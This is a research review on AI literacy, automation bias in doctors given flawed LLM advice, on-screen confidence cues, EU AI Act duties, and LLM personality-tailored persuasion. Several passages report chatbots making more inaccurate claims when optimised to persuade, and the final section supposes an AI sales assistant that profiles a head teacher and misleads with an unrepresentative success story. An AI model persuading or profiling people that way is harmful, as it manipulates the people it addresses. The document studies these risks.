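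Longer teaching may help people retain what they learn. Bishop et al. (2026) warn in *Critical Thinking Classes Can Reduce Common Biases* that the effects of training against bias can be modest and short-lived. But their class taught students to avoid five reasoning mistakes, including inferring a cause from a correlation alone, and its effects lasted at least 16 months.

An employer can test whether a course improves judgement of AI outputs by training a random half of the reviewers first. About two months later, all the reviewers would take the same test, made up of real outputs from the job, some with planted errors. They would get no reminder of the course and no list of error rates. The results would show whether the trained half had become better at telling correct outputs from faulty ones or only readier to reject outputs. If the course proves worthwhile, the employer can then train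 the other half.

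## Teaching people about AI and prompting them at the moment of decision

AI literacy training covers AI systems themselves, which courses in probability and bias teach little about. Employers can also change what people see while they work, for example by asking for their own answer before showing the AI's, or by putting a warning light beside doubtful advice.

### Three trials with doctors in Pakistan

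Ihsan Ayyub Qazi of Lahore University of Management Sciences and colleagues ran three randomised trials with doctors who had all taken AI training. In each trial, the doctors had about 75 minutes for up to six written patient cases. They gave possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each one, and the next steps they would take. Reviewers scored these answers as a percentage.

*The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* tested whether doctors trained to use language models diagnose better with one than without. All 58 doctors who finished the trial could use conventional resources, and half could also consult a model. Doctors with the model averaged 71.4% and those without it 42.6%, a difference of 27.5 percentage points after statistical adjustment. Both groups took about ten minutes a case. The model alone scored 11.5 points higher than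 the doctors who used it, so they would have scored higher by copying its answers.

Copying the AI's answer works only when that answer is right. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in which 44 doctors could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. All had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Half received the recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers put errors into the advice on three of the six cases. The trial's registry entry, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, describes the errors as subtle but clinically significant, and says trained doctors should be able to identify them.

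| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| Score for the top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% |

After adjustment, the errors lowered the reasoning score by 14.0 points and the top-diagnosis score by 18.3. Those averages include three cases in which both groups received sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the unadjusted gap of 11.6 points came entirely from the other three cases, where it would have averaged about 23 points. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of the doctors in each group consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the flawed advice was probably larger.

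Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, then tried to reduce the harm by changing what doctors saw on the screen. They gave 72 trained doctors six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which again contained errors in three cases. One group saw only the advice. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmarks and, for each case, a numerical rating and a traffic light that showed how confident three language models were in the advice.

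The doctors who saw these cues scored 7.6 points higher, with a 95% range from 1.4 to 13.9, so the true benefit could be anywhere from slight to about as large as the harm that wrong advice caused in the earlier trial.

In the plan that Lahore University of Management Sciences registered, the traffic light turns red when the models' average confidence is below ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy, and green only when all three models are 100% confident. Otherwise, it is orange. With a benchmark accuracy of 90%, ratings of 95%, 90% and 70% would turn the light red because they average 85%. Ratings of 100%, 100% and 90% would turn it orange because they average about 97%, but one model is less than 100% confident.

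### What the trials leave open

Because every doctor had taken AI training, the trials show that training does not remove the harm of wrong advice, but not whether it reduces that harm. Testing that would require a group of untrained doctors who saw the same flawed advice. If their scores had fallen from 85% to 61%, training would have roughly halved the loss, but if they had fallen only to 73%, it would have made no difference.

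The same limit applies to the gap between 71.4% and 42.6%, which measures how much access to an AI helped trained doctors. Untrained doctors might have gained just as much.

The trial with 44 doctors also had no group working without AI. Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Trust or Verify?* (2025), an earlier registration of the trial, lists only the groups with flawed and error-free advice. The gap between these groups therefore reflects both the harm of wrong advice, which can lead doctors away from a diagnosis they would otherwise have reached, and the loss of the help that right advice would have given. Doctors working without ChatGPT would have lacked that help too. The 42.6% from the earlier trial can't replace the missing group's score, because different doctors took part and the cases may have differed in difficulty.

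*AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared how tutors and lay people recruited online made decisions about tutoring, with and without AI. On questions where the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion made more mistakes than people who saw none. Subject experience gave some protection. When the AI gave an answer without an explanation, tutors got 66.0% of these questions wrong and lay people 75.5%.

### Automation bias or ordinary misinformation

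Qazi and colleagues attribute the harm in their trial to automation bias. Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that misinformation from any source can have this effect. In their view, doctors might have made the same mistakes after reading the same wrong diagnosis in a colleague's notes.

The trial can't rule that out, because every recommendation in it came from a machine. To isolate the machine's influence, researchers would have to give some doctors the same flawed text under a colleague's name. If those doctors followed it less often, automation bias would explain the difference.

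Other striking results also lack a comparison with human advice. In one experiment, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced readers rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. Among very experienced readers, it fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The review describes it as plausible that the fluent text of generative AI makes automation bias worse, but reports finding no study that tested this directly.

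The objection, if correct, affects the choice of remedy but doesn't make wrong advice any less dangerous to patients. Teaching doctors how AI fails should help if they trust machines too much. But if they struggle to spot a plausible wrong diagnosis from any source, they need better medical knowledge or a signal that a particular case needs checking.

### Comparing trained with untrained people

Some experiments outside medicine compare people with and without AI training. Clerc and colleagues gave French pupils aged 13 to 15 a two-hour workshop on how language models produce text, why a fluent answer can be wrong, and how to improve a prompt or follow up a poor answer. The pupils practised on small tasks unrelated to the later test. Two days later, 76 of them and 40 pupils who had not attended solved six science problems with a chatbot.

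Each problem came with a suggested prompt, which pupils could use or replace. Three of the six prompts left out information the chatbot needed, so they tended to produce vague or incomplete answers. The researchers did not tell the pupils this.

| | Workshop | No workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted an incomplete prompt | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| Accepted a complete prompt | 74.4% | 79.2% |
| Asked a follow-up question after using an incomplete prompt | 59.2% | 27.9% |
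| Average final score, out of 20 | 11.4 | 10.3 |

The workshop pupils became warier mainly of incomplete prompts. The small difference for complete prompts could be due to chance. Their judgements of whether the chatbot's answers were correct also reflected the quality of the prompt more closely. They scored higher at telling complete prompts from incomplete ones, but this difference could also be due to chance. The researchers suspect that the workshop mostly helped pupils act on problems they had noticed.

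Which classes attended the workshop depended on the school timetable. The trained classes may already have been better at science, but nobody measured this. Another 27 pupils took the workshop but missed the test. If they were weaker pupils, their absence made the workshop look more effective. The experiment took place in a single school, and the researchers did not test whether pupils checked facts against outside sources.

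In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) individually randomised only 36 participants, all in their last year at Estonian high schools. Nineteen spent about four minutes reading a text about how ChatGPT works, its limitations and how to use it wisely. The other 17 read only a short introduction. Everyone then saw eight maths puzzles with ChatGPT's answers, half of them wrong, and decided whether to use each answer.

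| | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full text | 63.2% | 48.7% | 14.5 points |
| Short introduction | 80.9% | 55.9% | 25.0 points |

The fall in accepted wrong answers may have been due to chance, but the larger fall in accepted right answers probably was not. The text seems to have made students more suspicious of ChatGPT in general without helping them tell which answers to suspect. Half the answers were right, so students who read the text made the correct choice about 57% of the time, compared with about 63% for the others.

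Rejecting a wrong answer also did little to help students find the right one. The 36 students saw 144 wrong answers in total and rejected 69. In those 69 cases, they chose from the four remaining options and got 22 right (32%), compared with about 25% expected from guessing.

Two earlier experiments that Puppart and Aru cite had better results. In 2021, Chiang and Yin found that briefly warning people that an AI performed worse on unfamiliar data reduced over-reliance. In 2023, Morrill and Noetel reported that a five-minute text reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance. Puppart and Aru suggest that people may trust the simulated AI systems in earlier research differently from ChatGPT. The content of the training may also matter, because people warned about unfamiliar data know which outputs to doubt, while people given a general account of how a chatbot works have to find the errors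 themselves.

The evidence on adults is harder to interpret. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) found that a tutorial meant to counter AI persuasion raised American adults' self-reported AI literacy, but self-ratings are a poor guide to performance. Puppart and Aru also cite a study in which clinicians who called themselves "not at all familiar" with machine learning were seven times as likely to choose a treatment that matched the AI's recommendation as those who called themselves "extremely familiar". Familiarity may have made clinicians more independent, or clinicians who were already confident may have learned more about AI.

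Students who have been taught about AI can still get mixed results from using it. Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, gave 185 second-year medical students a lecture on AI's capabilities and limitations, then had them rank possible diagnoses for a case before and after using a chatbot. Accuracy improved for 65 students, worsened for 26 and stayed the same for 94. Both the students who improved and those who got worse rated the AI as more influential than did those whose accuracy stayed the same. These students could apparently tell that the AI had changed their answers, but not whether the change was for the better.

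All the students attended the lecture, so this experiment can't show its effect either. None of these studies randomly assigned working professionals to training or no training and then had them judge the same outputs. An employer that uses these studies to justify a course is applying results that come mostly from teenagers to its own staff.

### Prompts built into the task

People may have forgotten what a course taught them by the time they need it, while an on-screen prompt appears with the output. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) lists several such measures that researchers have tried, including asking people for their own decision before showing the AI's, delaying the AI's recommendation and showing how certain the AI is. Its review of earlier work finds that explanations alone do not reduce over-reliance.

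Cognitive forcing functions are measures that make people think before they accept an answer. Zana Buçinca and colleagues reported in 2021 that these measures can reduce over-reliance on AI. One such measure, asking people to answer before they see the AI's answer, gives them something to compare it with. But it can also give them a reason to dismiss correct advice, since people tend to favour advice that matches their own view. In the dengue experiment, people answered first and then rejected much of the AI's correct advice. Asking people to answer first is therefore better suited to tasks in which they are at least as accurate as the AI than to tasks in which the AI is clearly more accurate.

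A forced pause may have a similar drawback. Puppart and Aru recorded how long students took to decide. Students who spent longer on the wrong answers accepted fewer of them (a correlation of −0.41), but those who spent longer on the right answers also rejected more of them (0.35). The students chose how long to take, however, so a forced pause might have a different effect.

Changing the words on the screen can also help. Puppart and Aru report that *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) found that explicit reminders to verify an AI's answers reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) cites evidence that people are less likely to accept a wrong answer that begins with a phrase like "I'm not sure, but...", though the effect depends on the phrasing. It also reports that explanations increased trust in both right and wrong suggestions, while sources made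 people more likely to accept right suggestions and less likely to accept wrong ones. Readers can check an answer against its source, but an explanation may only make the answer sound better.

More information does not necessarily improve people's judgement. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) compared several displays of advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. With one display, people followed 67.8% of the right advice and 56.2% of the wrong advice. With another, they followed 77.4% of the right advice and 64.6% of the wrong advice. The display affected how often people followed the AI, but the difference between how often they followed right and wrong advice hardly changed.

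These results suggest that a traffic light that changes with the case can show people which outputs are most likely to be wrong. A pause or a general reminder is the same for every case, so people still have to work that out themselves, as they do after a training course given weeks earlier.

The benchmark figure in the trial by Qazi and colleagues was a general cue, and probably a poor one. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) raises the question of what an accuracy of 85% on MMLU, a widely used test of language models' knowledge, would mean to an everyday user. The researchers in the trial had also made half of the advice wrong, so any benchmark accuracy above 50% would have overstated the reliability of the advice the doctors received. The traffic light may therefore have produced most of the benefit, but the trial did not test the two cues separately.

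None of these experiments randomly assigned some people to training and others to a prompt. The traffic light raised the scores of doctors who were already trained, but it might work just as well without training.

### When a green light is wrong

A traffic light is an AI output, so it has its own error rates. Suppose an AI gives 1,000 answers, 100 of them wrong, and a reviewer who reads them all catches half of the errors and misses the other 50. The employer then adds a light that turns green for 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones.

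| | Right answers | Wrong answers | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 720 | 20 | 3% |
| Orange or red | 180 | 80 | 31% |

The light separates the answers well. But if the reviewer now accepts every green answer unread, they miss the 20 errors among them, and if they still catch only half of the other 80, they miss another 40. The reviewer reads 260 answers instead of 1,000 but misses 60 errors instead of 50.

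To let through fewer errors than before, the reviewer would have to catch more than 50 of the 80 errors marked orange or red. That may be possible with so much less to read. But if the light turned green for half of the wrong answers, 50 errors would get through marked green, and the total would be no lower than before even if the reviewer caught all the rest.

The light is most likely to be wrongly green when the models that control it make the same mistake as the AI that gave the advice. In the registered plan, GPT-5.1 was both the source of the advice and one of the three rating models, alongside Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers deliberately put errors into the advice, so the rating models had a good chance of detecting them. GPT-5.1 is less likely to give a low rating to its own mistakes, and the other two models may share some of its weaknesses. The 7.6-point gain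 could therefore be larger than the gain in ordinary use.

The plan kept the standard safety warnings on screen even when the light was green, to guard against complacency. An employer could add a stronger safeguard by having someone check a random sample of green answers without using AI. In the example above, 100 green answers would contain about three errors on average. If a check of 100 found ten errors, the reviewer should stop accepting green answers unread.

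### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act covers both training and automation bias. Article 4, on AI literacy, has applied since February 2025 to providers, which develop AI systems or have them developed, and to deployers, which use them at work. It originally required both to "ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level" of AI literacy among their staff. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Defer And Clarify Obligations* reports that this duty was softened in July 2026.

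The European Union's amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), requires organisations to take measures to support the development of AI literacy among staff and others who operate AI systems for them. These measures should take account of people's knowledge and experience, the context in which they will use the system and the people it will affect. Organisations do not have to guarantee any individual a specific level of literacy. According to the preamble, a stricter duty did not suit every organisation and placed an extra burden on smaller companies. The European Commission must publish practical examples of how to comply.

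Mondaq's *The Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force Today* (2026) interprets this as a duty to document training and awareness programmes, but not to certify each person's competence. A short course of the kind that Puppart and Aru tested could count towards compliance even if its only effect was to make staff reject more correct answers.

Article 14 covers high-risk AI systems, which include some systems used in employment, education and law enforcement. Providers must design these systems so that the people who oversee them can understand their limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret their output correctly and override it. Article 26(2) requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

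These duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The July amendment postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems the Act classes as high-risk because of their use. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, it moved the date from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. A system on the market before its date will generally be exempt unless its design changes significantly, but public authorities' high-risk systems must comply by August 2030.

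Requiring people to be aware of automation bias is also weaker than requiring them to resist it. The 44 doctors in Pakistan had spent 20 hours learning about language models, including how to evaluate their output, but wrong advice still lowered their scores. Neither Article 4 nor Article 14 requires employers to test whether their staff can spot wrong outputs.

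## How messages are fitted to a reader's personality, and how well they work

A sender fits a message to a reader's personality by estimating their traits and then having an AI write to match them. Either step can go wrong, and even if neither does, the message may persuade no better than a good one written for everybody.

### Estimating a person's traits

Most researchers use the five-factor model, or Big Five, which rates personality on five scales. These are openness (interest in new ideas and experiences), conscientiousness (being organised and dependable), extraversion (being outgoing), agreeableness (warmth towards others) and neuroticism (a tendency to worry). Each trait is a matter of degree, so who counts as "high" depends on the cutoff used.

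The direct way to measure the traits is with a questionnaire. *Can LLMs Assess Personality?*, a 2026 paper on profiling by chatbot, describes a standard one with 50 items, ten for each trait. People may get bored with it or answer in ways that make them look good.

A sender who can't give people a questionnaire can estimate their traits from what they do online. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024) cites a finding that 300 Facebook likes are enough to judge someone's personality more accurately than their spouse can. Language models have done less well with text, though newer ones may do better. According to *Can LLMs Assess Personality?*, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4's estimates from Facebook posts correlated with people's questionnaire scores at 0.29 to 0.33, and another study of written text found correlations of about 0.25 to 0.40. If the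 scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.25 to 0.40 puts a person in the correct half of the population for a trait 58% to 63% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

### Why many recipients are misclassified

Suppose 20% of people are high in a trait, and an estimate is right 70% of the time, both for them and for everyone else. Among 1,000 people:

| | Labelled high | Labelled not high | Total |
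|---|---|---|---|
| High in the trait | 140 | 60 | 200 |
| Not high | 240 | 560 | 800 |
| Total | 380 | 620 | 1,000 |

Only 140 (37%) of the 380 people labelled high really are high. This percentage is the positive predictive value, calculated here for a personality label instead of an alarm.

A sender who writes one version for each label gives the right version to 700 of the 1,000 people (140 + 560). Sending everyone the version for people who are not high would suit 800. Targeting only the people with the most extreme estimates would reduce the mistakes but reach fewer people.

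### Writing a message to match

A message's wording can change a great deal while the facts stay the same. Xu, Zhou and Zhao (2026), in *How topic content shapes LLM personality-tailored persuasion*, had GPT-4 advertise a smartwatch that monitors health, takes calls and makes payments. For people high in openness, it described paying with a light touch at a café corner. To signal conscientiousness, the model tends to use words such as "efficient" and "excellence". Neither style gives the reader more evidence that the watch works well.

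*Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) distinguishes between personalising an AI's style to suit someone's personality and personalising its arguments to suit their demographic details and values. Several of the largest experiments tested only the second kind.

### What to compare a targeted message with

A targeted message may persuade people more than no message does, but no more than a good general message. Only a comparison with the general message shows whether targeting helped. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, made both comparisons in a sample of 8,587 Americans.

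GPT-4 wrote arguments of about 200 words, each on one of four political issues. For the targeted versions, it received between one and nine details about the reader, such as age, religion and party, but nothing about personality. Some people got a message based on incorrect details about them, and a control group got no message. Everyone then answered five questions about the issue.

| Message | Average rise in support compared with no message |
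|---|---|
| General | 6.20 points |
| Targeted, using the reader's own details | 4.83 points |
| Targeted, using the wrong details | 3.12 points |

The targeted messages worked, but the general ones did at least as well, and the difference between them could be due to chance. Giving GPT-4 more details about the reader made no clear difference either.

Comparing a targeted message only with a mismatched one can also mislead, because a general message may work better than either. On support for NATO, the general message raised agreement by 8.37 points, the targeted messages by 5.62 and the mismatched ones by 0.96. The differences between the targeted messages and each of the other two types were statistically significant.

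Some comparisons change the persuader as well as the personalisation. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Salvi and colleagues as evidence that personalisation raises the odds of persuasion by 81.2%. But according to *Annie, Are You Okay?*, that research compared a personalised AI with human debaters, so some or all of the advantage may have come from the AI being a better debater.

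### Evidence that matching personality helps

An early test used ads written by people. In *Personalized Persuasion* (2012), Hirsh and colleagues wrote five ads for a single product, one for each of the Big Five personality traits. The 324 participants rated an ad more positively the better it fitted their own traits. The study measured how much they liked the ads, not whether they bought anything.

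In 2024, Sandra Matz and colleagues published seven experiments with 1,788 people that extended this to AI. Xu and colleagues note that matching worked best for extraversion and openness. Matz's group tested 33 effects, and 20 were statistically significant in the expected direction. However, six of the experiments tested whether people preferred messages that suited their own traits or values to messages written for others, without comparing either to a general message.

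The seventh experiment did include general ads. It involved 297 people whose personalities the researchers knew from earlier questionnaires, and ChatGPT wrote each of them an ad based on their most distinctive trait. People who first saw a personalised ad for a weekend in Rome rated it 0.43 points higher on a seven-point scale than those who first saw a general one. They also said they would spend $117 more on the trip, though nobody in the experiment had to spend any money. For Nike sneakers, the differences in ratings and stated spending could both be due to chance.

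Simchon and colleagues took ten real political ads from Facebook and used a language model to score how well the text of each suited people high in openness. In two studies, about 1,240 people in the UK rated how persuasive the ads were on a scale from 1 to 5. Ratings fell by 0.07 points in one study and 0.08 in the other for each standard deviation of mismatch between person and ad. In two further studies, each with about 800 people, AI rewrote ads to suit high or low openness. The effect was smaller, at 0.03 points with ChatGPT and 0.01 with the older GPT-3, and the GPT-3 result could be due to chance.

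Small effects can add up when a campaign reaches millions of people. Simchon and colleagues estimate that replacing a typical mismatch with a perfect match would persuade an extra 2,490 people in every 100,000. But their estimate counts anyone who rated the ad above the middle of the scale as persuaded, which is much easier to achieve than a changed vote. It also compares matched ads with mismatched ones, so it doesn't show what a campaign would gain by replacing a good general ad with a matched one. Three later studies in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025) again found that personality-targeted political ads had an advantage over non-targeted ones.

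### Evidence that tailoring adds little

*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments in which GPT-4 argued against people's existing views. One, with 1,862 Americans, was about immigration, and the other, with 1,819, was about teachers' political views in the classroom. Some people read a general message and others read one tailored to their demographic and political characteristics. Two more groups had a six-turn conversation with GPT-4, which argued its case to one group and asked the other questions to help them persuade themselves.

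The general message, the tailored message and the direct argument changed attitudes by similar amounts. Most effects were between 2.5 and 4 percentage points compared with the control groups. The questioning approach was often the weakest. The experiments could detect differences between approaches of more than about 1.5 points, so they could have missed a smaller benefit from tailoring.

These results don't show that targeting never works. Teeny and Matz made that point about the earlier experiment. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) agreed in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, noting that they had tested one model and one way of prompting it.

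*Political micro targeting peril or fizzer*, a summary by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, describes a study in which researchers tested messages in surveys before choosing which to send to whom. On immigration, the targeted messages were more than twice as persuasive as the single best message. The researchers had data on what had persuaded similar people, whereas GPT-4 was given only a list of personal details.

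### What makes a chatbot persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), the largest study of AI persuasion, suggests that personalisation matters less than other features. In the study, 76,977 British adults each talked to one of 19 language models about political issues. They rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared their final ratings with those of people who had no persuasive conversation.

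The researchers personalised conversations by giving the model each person's initial opinion and their reasons for it. Some versions also used demographic and political details, but none used personality. The table compares the benefit of personalisation with that of other changes.

| Change | Added persuasive effect |
|---|---|
| Personalising the conversation | 0.43 points |
| Using ten times as much computing power to train the model | 1.59 points |
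| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, not just to be persuasive | 2.29 points |
| Having a second AI pick the most persuasive replies (open-source models) | 2.32 points |
| Having a conversation with GPT-4o instead of reading one message from it | 2.94 points |
| Using the March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 one | 3.50 points |

Hackenburg and colleagues report, in the version of their paper accepted by the journal *Science*, that conversations without personalisation had an average effect of 8.5 points. Personalisation made the conversations about 5% more persuasive, and no method of personalising added more than one point in any experiment.

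The most persuasive conversations contained the most information. On average, each additional fact-checkable claim was associated with 0.3 more points of persuasion. Telling the model to provide facts and evidence worked better than any other strategy, including storytelling. Telling it to appeal to people's moral values worked less well than simply telling it to be as persuasive as it could.

When the AI gave more information, it also made more mistakes. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers also worked out which combination of features would be most persuasive. In conversations with that combination, the AI made about 22 checkable claims, and 30% of them were inaccurate, compared with 16% in the average conversation.

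The false claims themselves may not have persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The errors may be a by-product of making so many claims. Either way, readers could be wrong to take a large number of specific facts as a sign of accuracy.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that leading models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, changed political attitudes more than expert human persuaders did. Because the study compared AI with people, it can't show how much fitting a message to an individual adds to an AI's persuasiveness.

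### How the topic changes the effect

Xu and colleagues found that personality matching works better when the message keeps to the main selling points. Their three studies involved 618 people in China, nearly all with degrees. Participants saw pairs of messages, one written for people high in a trait and one for people low in it, and said which was more persuasive.

In the first study, GPT-4 wrote messages about a smartwatch and a flu vaccine without instructions on which features to mention. Only one of the four combinations of topic and trait showed a reliable matching effect. The smartwatch message for people high in openness described the watch as "a timepiece of art" but included little about what it did. In the second study, the researchers told GPT-4 which features to mention in both versions, and matching effects appeared in nearly all the tests. In the third study, which covered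 five other topics, they appeared in 16 of 18 tests, with differences of 0.27 to 0.68 standard deviations between people high and low in a trait.

The first two studies used different participants at different times, so something other than the instructions could explain part of the improvement. None of the three studies included a general message.

Some styles also suited a topic so well that people preferred them regardless of personality. Extraverted messages did better for a music festival, and warm, agreeable ones did better for disaster relief. The overall preference for the extraverted festival message was about 0.7 standard deviations. Even the largest matching effect in the study was too small to cancel that out, so introverts probably preferred the extraverted message too, and sending them a quieter version would probably have worked less well than sending everyone the same lively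 ad.

### Shared opinions, real donations and repeated messages

In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (Eder, Lechner and Jakesch, 2026), 1,000 people interacted with AI assistants that had been given particular opinions and personalities. People found an assistant more persuasive and trustworthy when it shared their opinions, but matching their personality had little or no effect. The study varied the assistant's own personality and did not test arguments chosen to suit the user's personality.

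*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) reports two experiments, with 658 and 642 Americans, that used real money, although only ten cents per person. Participants read six short appeals for cancer charities and could divide the money between the charities and themselves. GPT-4.5 wrote half the appeals and people wrote the rest. Some appeals were general, some were tailored to the reader's age, gender, politics and religiosity, and some were tailored to a very different person.

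In the first experiment, personalised appeals raised no more than general ones. In the second, each personalised appeal received an average of 13.7% of the money, compared with 11.1% for a general one, a difference of about a quarter of a cent. The AI's appeals were the same in both experiments, but the second used new human writers, who wrote for people like themselves. These writers may have understood their readers better, or the results may differ by chance.

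Targeting might also work gradually. In *Personality as Relational Infrastructure* (2026), 90 people rated messages encouraging physical activity. The total number of personality-matched messages a person saw mattered more than whether any particular message matched. If this preliminary result holds, experiments with a single message could underestimate the effect of a long campaign.

### Why the results disagree

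Much of the disagreement comes from researchers comparing different things. Suppose a matched message is exactly as persuasive as a general one, and a mismatched message is two points less persuasive. An experiment that compares matched with mismatched messages will show a two-point benefit, while one that compares matched with general messages will show none. Most evidence for personality matching comes from the first kind of experiment, and most evidence against tailoring comes from the second.

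The experiments also measured different outcomes. Those that found a benefit mostly asked people how persuasive a message was, while those that found little or none measured people's opinions on the issue. Simchon and colleagues defend ratings by citing a meta-analysis in which ratings correlated at 0.41 with attitudes or intentions, but that correlation accounts for only about 17% of the differences between people. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) cites experiments in which changing a chatbot's emotional language and apparent personality affected people's trust and empathy without consistently changing their donations.

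The large experiments that found little or no benefit tailored messages to demographic details and political views rather than personality, so they don't show whether matching personality would have worked better. A direct test would compare a personality-matched message with the best general one and measure what people then believed or did. The experiment with the Rome and sneaker ads comes closest, and it found a clear benefit for one of the two products.

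Hackenburg and Margetts suggest three reasons tailoring to demographic details might fail. The best arguments may appeal to nearly everyone, GPT-4 may be wrong about what a group believes, or it may treat all members of a group as stereotypes. A model may also leave out its strongest argument while adapting its style, as the smartwatch ads suggest.

Most of these experiments also relied on people's own reports of their personality. A sender who has to estimate personality from online traces will make more mistakes. Suppose a matched message is one point more persuasive than a general one, and a mismatched message is one point less persuasive. Among the 380 people labelled high in the earlier example, the targeted message would match 140 and mismatch 240, so on average it would do about a quarter of a point worse than the general one.

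## Whether these skills protect against personality-targeted messages

A targeted message can mislead its reader even if it is no more persuasive than a good general one. Suppose a software company's AI sales assistant contacts a head teacher who knows little about AI. The company has inferred from the head's online posts that the head is conscientious and tends to worry. The assistant recommends a reading programme and tells the story of another careful head, at a similar small rural school, who hesitated, bought the programme and saw reading scores rise. The story is true, but scores rose at only six of the 40 schools that bought the programme.

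### How a fitted message could weaken each skill

The base rate of success is 6 in 40, or 15%. The story should barely change that estimate, because the company could have found one like it whether scores had risen at six schools or at 30. But Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman argued in the 1970s that people often predict the outcome that best fits a description, with little regard for how accurate such a prediction can be. A story about a similar head at a similar school can therefore lead the head to expect the same result. The similarity could matter, since small rural schools might benefit more than others, but the head would need to know how many of those schools improved to tell.

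A story tailored to someone's personality may lead them to neglect the base rate more than an ordinary story would, but this is only an inference. Experiments on personality targeting have mostly measured how persuasive people find a message, not how they use a base rate. In the largest study of AI persuasion, chatbots were more persuasive when they used facts and evidence than when they told stories, which counts somewhat against the idea.

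People can also mistake a message that feels suited to them for a valid one. The head may feel that the company understands them and take this as a sign that the programme would suit the school. The evidence for this link is mixed. In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, people felt that an AI had influenced their decision more when it adapted its arguments to them (average rating 5.20, compared with 4.46). They did not rate its answers as detectably better or more trustworthy, so a tailored message may influence people without seeming more valid.

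Finally, people may check a message less if it matches what they already believe. Researchers have tested part of this link, finding that mental-health staff and police officers trusted AI advice more when it agreed with them. *Advice from artificial intelligence*, a review, raises the possibility that an AI adviser designed to cater to someone's preferences could lead to confirmation bias. But a message can fit a reader's personality without fitting their beliefs. A worrier who receives an alarming argument against their own view still has good reason to check it. The idea that people check a message less when it matches their personality, rather than their opinions, is therefore an inference.

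### Why a feeling of fit is poor evidence

The Barnum effect is people's readiness to accept vague descriptions of themselves as accurate. In 1948 the psychologist Bertram Forer gave 39 students a personality test and, a week later, handed each of them a description supposedly based on their answers, with lines such as "You have a tendency to be critical of yourself." On average, they rated its accuracy at 4.30 out of 5. Forer then revealed that they had all received the same text, which he had assembled from an astrology book.

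Professionals can be fooled too. A year earlier, Ross Stagner had given personnel managers bogus profiles based on sources such as horoscopes. More than half called their profile accurate, and almost none called it wrong. Later research found that people rate such descriptions as more accurate when they believe the text was written for them, when they respect its source, and when it is mostly positive. An AI-written message can easily meet all three conditions.

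General descriptions also feel personal, so feeling that a message fits is weak evidence that it was written for the reader. Suppose 95% of people feel that a message written for them fits, and 85% feel the same about one written for everybody. The feeling then multiplies the odds that the message is personal by 95 ÷ 85, or about 1.1, which raises a 50% chance to only about 53%. Even a message that describes the reader perfectly may give bad advice.

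The effect also occurs when people think the source is an AI. In *Super-intelligence or Superstition?* (2024), people read fictitious predictions about their own behaviour, attributed to AI, astrology or a personality assessment. They generally found all three convincing, and rated the predictions as slightly more personal than valid. *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction* (2024) reports that positive predictions seemed more valid, reliable and useful. It warns that an AI assistant's praise for a doctor's choices could unduly influence medical decisions. This warning goes further than the evidence, because believing a flattering prediction about oneself is different from accepting advice about a patient.

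### A tutorial on how language models work

AI literacy might protect people from AI persuasion more generally. In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Qihui Fan and colleagues randomly assigned 274 American adults to an interactive tutorial of about 15 minutes or an 11-minute video on the history of AI. In the tutorial, people played the part of a language model in training. They predicted the next word in a text, imitated example answers, and chose whichever of two answers a scoring system rated higher. In one task, the example suggested that New York had once been the American capital, and people had to name New York as the capital to score. This was meant to show how flawed training data can lead a model to state falsehoods.

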